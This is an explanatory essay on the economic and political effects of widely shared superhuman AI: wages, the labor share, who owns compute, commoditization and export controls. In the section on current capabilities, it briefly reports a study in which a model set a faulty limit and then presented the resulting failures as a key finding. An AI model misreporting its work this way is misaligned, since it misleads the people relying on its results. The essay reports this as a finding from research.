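# How widely shared superhuman AI could reshape economies and societies without a single dominant owner

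## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that does nearly all useful mental work better and more cheaply than people. Nobody has built it yet. Much of the writing about it concerns a world where one company, government or machine ends up in charge. A less familiar argument is that life would change deeply even if power stayed spread out. People earn wages, pay taxes, vote and win respect in societies that need their work, and widely shared superhuman AI might end that need.

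In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will become able to do most of the work that now needs people.
2. Many parties will have such AI, and none of them will be able to dictate to the rest.
3. Wages, tax revenue, political rights and social standing depend to a large degree on human work and judgment being scarce.
4. Parties in competition will use AI in place of people wherever it does the job better or more cheaply, because those who hold back lose ground.
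5. So competition among many owners can remove these supports without anyone planning it.

Whether AI will be able to do most work and whether many parties will hold it are empirical questions that can't be settled yet. Even Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, writes only that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if capabilities keep advancing. How much competition limits anyone's choices is also partly an empirical question, since laws and customers' tastes can weaken its pressure. The sharpest dispute is over the claim that wages, taxes, rights and standing depend on scarcity. This combines four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

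The claim about taxes is simpler than the claim about wages, which is explained below. A government that taxes wages loses revenue when wages fall as a share of national income, unless it finds something else to tax. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, analyze long-term US scenarios in which people lose jobs and more income goes to the owners of capital. The responses they consider include changes to how capital is taxed and owned. A state could replace the lost revenue by taxing the machines' owners, but whether it is able and willing to do so depends on politics.

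*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers whether people might lose political rights once their labor is no longer needed. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because elites gained from having skilled workers, and because literate workers living close together in towns could strike if they were denied the vote. If workers were no longer needed, these institutions might not last. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little economic value, above all the elderly. This is a good reply but a limited one, because pensioners vote and their pensions come from economies that still need most adults to work. No welfare state has yet existed in an economy where almost nobody's labor is needed.

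Social standing is the hardest of the four to be precise about. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), openly speculates that students and the idle rich seem to do all right without jobs, while the unemployed do worse, plausibly because they have lost a source of purpose and respect. The loss of respect might fade if nobody won respect by earning money.

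### One owner or many

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the name "singleton" to the extreme case of concentrated power, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart. It could even be a moral code, if everyone enforced it on everyone else and it was detailed enough to steer the whole world. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

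A single dominant owner is one company, state, person or AI system able to decide the main course of events. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several parties hold comparable AI and none can dictate to the rest. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* uses "multipolar" for any situation where no single agent takes over.

Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and to technologies such as better surveillance that could help a central power keep control, though cryptography might have the opposite effect. If he is right, a multipolar world is only a phase, but its end could be a long way off, and a few decades of competition might be enough for the argument to hold. Others expect the phase to last. *Superintelligence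 17* names Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal of them.

Having many owners can limit the damage when one goes bad. Bostrom notes that people can emigrate from a bad state and its neighbors can overtake it, whereas if a singleton (a single power at the top of the world order) goes bad, the whole civilization does too. But many owners may lack a way to solve problems that need everyone to act together, such as avoiding arms races. Superhuman AI could create a similar problem. Every firm and government might prefer a world in which people keep their roles, yet each might still gain by replacing its own people with AI.

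Chapter 11 gives a forecast for such a world that holds only if cheap substitutes for human workers are introduced quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, human wages would then settle at around the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. Capital would earn all of the income, which would be very large. People who own capital would become very wealthy, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. The forecast is weaker if any of the conditions is missing. For instance, heavy regulation could keep people in jobs for a long time, at least in places that could withstand being less efficient than their rivals.

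### Hammers, hands and horses

Labor is the work people do. Capital is the stock of tools, buildings, software and other things people use in production, and it now includes AI and the chips it runs on. The labor share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional US figure of 60 percent for labor, which leaves 40 percent for capital.

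Suppose a workshop has ten carpenters and ten hammers. An eleventh hammer is nearly useless because nobody is free to swing it. If there are a hundred hammers, nobody will pay much to hire one, and nearly all of the workshop's income goes to the carpenters. Hammers and carpenters are gross complements, which means that having more of one lowers its share of income. Now suppose the workshop brings in machines that drive nails by themselves, each as fast as a carpenter. Ten machines working beside ten carpenters do half the nailing and earn half the income, and ninety machines earn nine tenths. Machines and carpenters are gross substitutes, which means that having more of one raises its share. The carpenters also can no longer charge more per nail than it costs to hire a machine to drive it.

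Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is below 1 for gross complements and above 1 for gross substitutes. In the standard model, if two tasks start with equal prices and equal shares of spending, each task's share after a price change is proportional to its new price raised to the power 1 − σ. If the price of one task falls by half, its share drops from 50 percent to about 41 when σ is 0.5, because buyers want only somewhat more of it, but rises to 67 percent when σ is 2.

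Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 for different tasks, while acknowledging that estimates fall on both sides of 1. Within any single task they treat machines and workers as perfect substitutes. The combination is less odd than it sounds. A machine can take a task away from people completely and still make the tasks that people keep more valuable, because those have become the bottleneck. Full automation is the state in which machines can do every task needed for production, physical tasks included, and at that point people have no bottleneck left to occupy. (What happens to wages on the way there depends heavily on the model.)

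Working horses went through both stages, and chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* uses them as a warning, in a passage reprinted in Afflictor's blog post *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*. Carriages and ploughs complemented horses by making them more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers. Some horses kept jobs where they still had an advantage, such as police work, but most of the remaining horses are kept because people enjoy riding and racing. Human workers might similarly keep some jobs if customers still prefer a human musician or leader to an equally good machine. The passage leaves open how common such preferences would be. It also describes the analogy as inexact, because nobody has made a complete substitute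 for a horse, such as a cheap device that runs on hay and feels and behaves like one.

Most economists reject the comparison between workers and horses. Wassily Leontief made it in 1966, and in 1982, with US unemployment above 10 percent, he seemed to be on the right track. Then unemployment came down and mostly stayed down. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* argues that the comparison deserves a second look because the usual reasons for optimism about workers once held for horses too. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains created so much local hauling to and from the stations. The optimistic view held until a general substitute for horses arrived, and even then the change took decades. By the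 paper's account, the US horse population had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960, a slower fall than Bostrom's figures imply.

The same essay explains why comparative advantage did not save the horse. Comparative advantage is the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything should have something useful to do, which is whatever they are least bad at. The principle does not guarantee that this work will earn enough to live on. Say a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. That frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

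The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects smart machines to keep complementing human workers, with only a change in which workers they complement. He thinks people who are good at working with machines will grow very rich and pay others well to be something like personal servants, such as coaches, companions, and doctors whose real job is to persuade and reassure. This could happen, but only if rich people want a human for the role or machines are bad at it. The reading-group post counters that once a machine can do everything a person can do, it is hard to imagine the person earning more than the machine costs to run.

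Unlike horses, people can also own the machines and vote on who gets the proceeds. I think this difference matters more for most readers' prospects than any of the points above.

### Using AI, owning it and deciding what it does

"Widely shared AI" could mean that many people can use AI (access), receive the income from it (ownership), or decide what it does (control). A woman who uses a free chatbot every day has access, but she owns no shares in the company that makes it, so she receives none of the profit. She also has no say in the chatbot's rules or in whether the company starts charging for it or shuts it down. A world with fifty owners and billions of users in her position could still be multipolar.

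People can also own shares in AI companies without controlling them. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) compares two ways of spreading the gains. A government could give every citizen non-resellable shares in the top AI companies, or nationalize the companies and pay out the profits through a public fund. Citizens would receive similar incomes either way, but only nationalization would put the companies under outside control. Trammell and Ho similarly distinguish between controlling the income from capital and controlling the capital itself. Someone living on a cash payment from the state can influence AI firms only by voting for the politicians who regulate them, while someone with voting shares can also vote as a shareholder.

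*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that humanity might live well as a class of rentiers, but argues that this would not happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people owned the capital at the start. Owners could lose control, for instance, if they could not follow what their AI managers were doing and would fall behind rivals by slowing them down to check. They would still legally own the capital. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles, worry that whole societies could lose control in a similar way.

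### What AI can do in December 2026

The best AI models are already superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The writer Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board) or "jagged AGI". Such models still make mistakes in ordinary office work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models their own research group's regular work and marked it as they would an employee's. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not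 return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding. However, Fable 5.1 usually made basic charts correctly on the first try, so the group dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard. The economy as a whole is much further from full automation. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks, by a conservative count, and that people used it about 10 percent of the time on those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent of the work.

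There are faint signs that AI is affecting jobs. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) studied AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. He estimated each US public firm's exposure from how its share price moved with weekly use of agents, and compared this with 34.8 million job postings. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and fewer postings don't necessarily mean layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect on the US labor market, with unemployment at 4.2 percent and no relative worsening among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. Both findings can be right, since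 firms can stop hiring junior staff well before the effect shows up in unemployment figures.

Forecasters mostly expect AI's economic effects to stay small for a while. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the US economy in 2030. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI, but only small declines in labor force participation and growth of 2.5 percent a year. This is evidence for mild effects, but only over a short horizon, and "substantial advances" may fall well short of superhuman AI. Korinek and colleagues think the muted data so far are equally consistent with effects that will stay modest and effects that have barely begun. Even in their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 but no physical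 work, because they left rapid advances in robotics out of the model.

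## How AI capability spreads and who earns from it

Far more people use AI than own any part of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, serves around one billion users, according to the research group Epoch AI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A handful of other companies own most of the chips used to serve them. Whether superhuman AI would spread as unevenly depends on how many parties hold each layer of the industry, from chip factories to users, and on which of them can charge more than their costs.

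### From chips to users

Chipmaking, the bottom layer of the AI industry, has the fewest owners. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the memory that goes with them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites a projection that AI chips' share of TSMC's output from one advanced process will rise from 9 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the big cloud companies have supply contracts that run for years, so even a well-funded newcomer would have to wait for supplies.

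Compute is the processing power AI needs, along with the chips and electricity behind it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its estimate may miss some owners. Use is more spread out than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. None of the five was far ahead, since OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceX's AI lab in fifth place. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Microsoft and Google also sell their own AI, so both labs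 rent from a competitor.

Models spread more easily than chips because some developers give them away. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's servers. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.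 If the lag stayed under a year, open-weight models would match the first superhuman AI within that time, provided that someone still chose to publish them and the leader had not used its head start to shut everyone else out.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Companies charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold in the two years to March 2025. It also found that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

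The newest abilities can still be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) mentions a breakthrough by OpenAI on the reasoning test ARC-AGI for which running the model alone reportedly cost $3,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of reaching any given level of ability soon drops. If so, rich users would get each new ability first, and everyone else would get it cheaply later.

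### The same model with ten dollars or ten million

Suppose two people can use the same AI model, and an agent costs $1 an hour to run. A person with $10 can run one agent for ten hours, while a person with $10 million can run ten thousand agents day and night for nearly six weeks.

Google reported in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines and that the agents may have copied public code, since simple operating systems are a common student project. Even so, Google's figure gives a rough idea of what a large job costs.

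| | Budget of $10 | Budget of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours at $1 an hour | 10 | 10 million |
| Projects at Google's reported price | about 1 percent of one | about 10,900 |
| Agent-hours if the price falls tenfold | 100 | 100 million |

As the last row shows, a fall in price gives both people more agent-hours, but the richer one still has a million times as many. This gap doesn't matter for many purposes. Someone who wants to translate a letter or fill in a tax return may need only a few cents' worth of AI, and a larger budget won't improve the result much.

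A bigger budget matters more when people search for something hard to find. Say each attempt to design a useful new material costs $1 and has a one in a thousand chance of success. Ten attempts have about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one success, while ten thousand almost always produce one. Someone with $10 million could spend $10,000 on this problem and the same amount on each of 999 others. Budgets matter most in contests such as lawsuits, trading and advertising, where each side's result depends on what the other side spends. If the richer person reinvests the winnings, the next contest is even more uneven.

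The poorer person can stretch the money by using a cheaper model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that in the spring of 2026, a million output tokens cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model. Ten dollars bought 400,000 tokens from Claude or 8.7 million from MiniMax. A weaker model given many attempts will sometimes do better than a stronger one given a single attempt, but the richer person can buy those extra attempts too.

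### Where the income goes if models become commodities

A commodity is a product that buyers regard as the same whoever sells it. If two labs have equally good models that cost $1 per million tokens to run, and one charges $2, the other can charge $1.90 and take all the customers. The price keeps falling until both charge about $1, which covers the cost of running the models but leaves nothing to pay for training them. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur think it fits the market for AI models unusually well, because at least three companies make models of similar quality, public tests let customers see how similar they are, and switching takes little effort.

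The history that Narayanan and Kapur review is discouraging for companies that build infrastructure. In the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit. At a margin of 5 percent, AI companies would need revenue of $16 trillion a year to recover $4 trillion of investment in five years. But Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railways, power companies and telecom companies could not keep the gains, in which case lightly regulated AI companies might do better.

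If competition pushes prices down, the gains go to users. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect users to get most of the new value, partly because customers will switch to open-weight models if the best labs charge too much. A person who would have paid $500 for a piece of work and gets it for $5 is $495 better off. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus, and people can receive it without owning any shares.

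Many AI users are businesses, which may keep the savings rather than lower their prices. Suppose an AI reads medical scans almost for free. If dozens of clinics compete for patients, the patients will pay less. If every clinic needs medical records that one company controls, that company can raise its fee until it has taken most of the saving. If a single chain owns all the clinics, the chain can keep the saving.

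In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect new models to become commodities within months, and the most lasting wealth to go to whoever holds "scarce, controllable positions of economic power" that AI must pass through to be useful, such as the owner of the records. The title comes from Lenin, who in 1922 defended concessions to private trade by arguing that the state still held the vital branches of the economy. Railways are one precedent, since the people who made the great American railroad fortunes never built a locomotive. One modern candidate is the payment channels for digital dollars, whose owners could charge fees on a growing volume of trade.

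Part of this argument is true by definition. Manidis and Roberts call a position a commanding height, rather than a temporary bottleneck, only if its holder captures lasting gains, so a position that stopped being profitable would no longer count. The rest is a bet that many such positions will exist and that investors can recognize them in time. Their example of Warren Buffett suggests that recognizing them is difficult even for very good investors. He kept buying newspapers until 2012, then sold them all in 2020 for less than half of what he had paid.

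The chain of clinics illustrates another possibility, that a few very large firms win. Companies tend to become less efficient as they grow, because managers can't watch everything and information gets lost between departments. A firm run by AI could put copies of its best manager in every department, so it might grow without these problems. It could also outspend rivals on agents and buy promising newcomers. But smaller firms could rent managers just as good. Large firms would then win only where size brings something that money can't quickly buy, such as private data or long-standing supply contracts, or where entering the market is enormously expensive, as with a chip factory. Even there, competition authorities might block the mergers.

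The leading labs don't want to supply a cheap input to other companies' products, and Narayanan and Kapur expect them to avoid this by selling finished products and services built on their models. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which works inside a company's teams somewhat like an employee. Such an assistant gradually picks up what everyone in the company knows. Unless the customer can move that knowledge to a rival's product, replacing the assistant would be very costly, and its maker could raise the price. Competition between models would then protect customers much less. But Microsoft and Google already sell office software to most large companies, so they may get their own assistants into those companies first.

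AI labs' finances in 2026 fit more than one of these explanations. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, more than double the first quarter's $4.8 billion, and its first operating profit, of about $559 million, or about 5 percent of revenue. The company expected to return to losses later in the year. By August its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

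AI labs can collect a lot of money, but it's less clear that they can keep it. Thin profits could mean that rivals are forcing prices down, or that the labs are choosing to invest in growth. Garicano and Saa-Requejo suspect that the labs have little choice but to invest, because a lab that stops paying for the next model falls behind. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980. They see the largest rents (income above what it takes to keep an asset in use) going to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory chip makers for now.

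### How quickly institutions can change

All of these gains depend on people and companies using AI for something valuable. *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which gave their newsletter its name, argues that this will take decades. In the essay, "normal" means that a new method changes the economy only after someone has turned it into a product and organizations have rearranged their work around it, and that each step can happen only so fast. The term doesn't imply small effects, since it also covers electricity and the internet.

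Their main precedent for slow adoption is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious after failures like that of Epic, a medical software company. Its tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

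Kapoor and Narayanan also distrust the usual evidence of rapid adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their reply to critics, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried them on a given day. A billion people may therefore have access to AI but use it very little.

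The data for 2026 support them in part. According to the Stanford AI Index, cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, companies use AI agents for only a single-digit share of activity in nearly all business functions. That fits the estimate by Korinek and colleagues that AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The obstacles are also familiar. In the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organizations that help firms adopt AI report that many managers doubt the returns and lack the necessary skills and data.

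Anthropic's revenue growth is harder to reconcile with the idea that adoption takes decades. Companies that doubled their spending in a quarter presumably found uses for AI, whereas a person might try a chatbot once out of curiosity. Much of the growth came from coding, where regulation is light and a programmer can often tell quickly whether the result works. Adoption could still be slow in hospitals and courts, but its speed in coding suggests that delays come partly from features of each industry and that some industries could change within a few years.

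Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) also use software in the most recent defense of their view, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe an engineer's job as a sandwich. AI has sped up the middle, writing the code, but people still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. These outer layers require a deep understanding of the code and the business, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) explains in a summary of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better AI alone will overcome these limits.

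This is persuasive about today's AI, which still makes mistakes that an employer would not accept. Superhuman AI, by definition, would also be better than people at nearly all of the deciding and checking. People would still be needed to take legal responsibility, because a court can't fine or jail a model. That would protect some human jobs, but perhaps not many, since one person could sign for the work of a thousand agents. Legislatures could also let companies insure against an AI's mistakes instead of requiring a person to sign. New firms could speed up adoption by organizing around AI from the start, since they would have no old departments to rearrange.

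Kapoor and Narayanan consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and decline to forecast what follows the advanced but limited AI of their essay. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Their evidence makes a slow start more likely, which would give societies more time to prepare, but it is little help in predicting where the process would end.

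### Rules on releases and exports

Governments can also slow the spread of AI on purpose. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed a rumored executive order under which US companies would voluntarily let outsiders evaluate their models before release. They considered the order, which followed in June, a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare for new cyberattacks and other misuse. They oppose stronger limits on what companies may release, because such limits take useful tools away from everyone to stop a few criminals, and because foreign rivals can match the best models within months.

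A delay before release also changes who has power in the meantime. The company that built the model can keep using it, and the government may be able to as well, while customers and competitors wait. A few weeks' delay would matter little compared with the existing lag of open-weight models, but a permanent one would matter a great deal. Manidis and Roberts expect the frontier to split permanently into commercial models and a separate class that the American and Chinese states keep secret for their own use.

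The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to add curbs on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and tighter security at American labs, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. If these measures slowed Chinese developers, they would also hurt customers in other countries, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, which help keep prices down for everyone.

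China could cause the same loss by restricting exports. It published draft export controls on AI technology in October 2026, and the most important question for users abroad is how the final rules will treat future open-weight models. Existing models would stay in circulation because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. But at the current pace of progress, they would be well behind the frontier within a year.

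Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that countries dependent on both the United States and China form a coalition to fund a shared open-weight model as insurance, keeping it one or two steps behind the frontier. This would cost far less than competing for the lead in a field where US private investors spent $286 billion in 2025. The shared model would protect the members' companies if Washington or Beijing rationed access, or if a single supplier tried to lock them in. It would be less useful in contests where a slightly better model is enough to win.

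## Wages when machines can do most work

AI can lower a person's pay by doing the same work for less, or raise it by making the work people do alongside AI more productive. Economists use task models to estimate which effect is larger. The answer can change quickly as machines take on more tasks. In the same model, wages may rise while machines do half of all tasks and collapse when they do nine tenths.

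### How machines take over a task

Suppose a lawyer costs a firm $60 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, so each review costs $30. If an AI system can do a review for $40, the lawyer keeps the task. If it can do one for $10, the firm switches to the AI. Korinek and colleagues apply this rule to every task in the US economy. The cost of task i is

cᵢ = min( w / (A·lᵢ), r / kᵢ )

where w is the wage, r is the cost of renting a unit of capital, lᵢ and kᵢ are how much of the task a unit of labor or capital gets done, and A is the stock of ideas, which makes people more productive. Total output Y combines the amounts yᵢ of all the tasks:

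Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight ωᵢ is the task's initial share of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / Σ(ωᵢ²/yᵢ). Output then falls toward zero if any task goes undone.

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, designing buildings and constructing them. If AI produced unlimited free designs, output would only double, because construction would limit it. If all the designers then became builders, output would reach four times its original level.

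When σ is below 1, tasks that machines can't do also take a growing share of spending. If contract review and courtroom work each made up half of a client's bill, and AI cut the price of a review from $30 to $10, courtroom work would rise to 63 percent of the bill.

To add up such effects across the economy, Korinek and colleagues use an approximation:

change in average wage ≈ m·d·a − (2/3) × change in r

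Here m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is how often people use AI on them, and a is the productivity gain from each use. The 2/3 is capital's 40 percent share of income divided by labor's 60 percent share.

In the formula, the number of tasks people lose affects wages only through r, the cost of capital. As machines take over tasks, companies need more of them. If companies can build more without raising the cost of capital, workers on average receive the whole gain. If chips, power plants and buildings take years to arrive, the owners of existing ones can charge more, and wages rise less or even fall.

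### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the model for three scenarios and do not assign probabilities to them. In the table, "cognitive" workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62 percent of US employment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
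| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results, compared with no AI** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Levels in 2030** | | | |
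| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive unemployment | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the substantial scenario, m·d·a is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, representing a 57 percent gain. If the cost of renting capital stayed the same, the average wage would be about 5.5 percent higher than without AI. But demand for machines raises that cost by 4.6 percent, which reduces the wage gain to about 2 percent.

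The labor share depends much more directly on how many tasks people lose. In this scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's tasks and replaces the worker in three quarters of them, or 9 percent of all tasks. New tasks make up for a quarter of that, so labor loses 6.75 percent of its share. It regains about 2 percent because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, and loses another 1.5 percent because capital gets more expensive. The net loss of about 6 percent lowers labor's share of income from 60 percent to 56 percent.

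In the extreme scenario, the economy is 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI, and labor gets 45 percent of it. Since 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, workers together earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Owners of capital get 0.55 × 1.32 ≈ 0.73 instead of 0.40, so the whole gain goes to them.

Within the workers' total, pay shifts substantially between groups. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less per job and hold 21.5 percent fewer jobs than in mid-2026, so their combined pay ends 31 percent below its path without AI. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. For example, AI might speed up building design and so increase demand for construction workers.

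Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasizes the unchanged total. Labor's share can fall without labor income falling if the economy grows enough. When he extended the scenarios to ten years, total labor income fell short only in the modest one. He also thinks people would adjust more easily than Korinek and colleagues suggest, because young people can choose nursing from the start as accountants retire, without those accountants having to retrain as nurses.

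Retirement can absorb the job losses only if they happen slowly enough. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of accountants retire each year. Even if nobody joined the profession, it would shrink by only roughly 9 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, and by 25 percent in a decade. In the extreme scenario, more than a fifth of cognitive jobs disappear in three and a half years. Millions of people would have to change occupation in mid-career or go without work, and compensating them would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year.

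The results also depend on how fast companies can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends 9 percent below its path without AI if companies can add capital only slowly, and 30 percent above it if they can add any amount at the usual return. Korinek and colleagues lean toward the view that companies can add capital fairly quickly, because they can build data centers in a year or two.

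Workers could fare worse than they do in the model, which leaves out two possibilities. One is rapid progress in robotics, so the 34 percent raise for electricians, cooks and builders assumes that machines can't do their jobs. The other is a fall in demand, although laid-off workers spend less and that can put other people out of work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lists doubts from economists who reviewed the work. Some questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. Others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

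### Workers that anyone can copy

Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, but the owner of a program that does the same job can copy it as soon as there is hardware to run it on. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson worked out how this would affect wages.

While machines that can replace people remain too expensive, cheaper computers raise wages by making people more productive. Once such a machine costs no more than a worker, owners keep adding copies until one more worker earns them no more than one more copy. From then on, wages follow the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years. At that rate, a job that paid $20 an hour when machines first cost no more than workers would pay about 63 cents ten years later. Pay could drop below what a person needs to live on, since a machine may cost less than that to run.

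With Hanson's numbers, the economy would meanwhile double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, so people who owned a steady share of the capital could become rich while their wages vanished. The wage models don't estimate how many people would own enough capital to live on.

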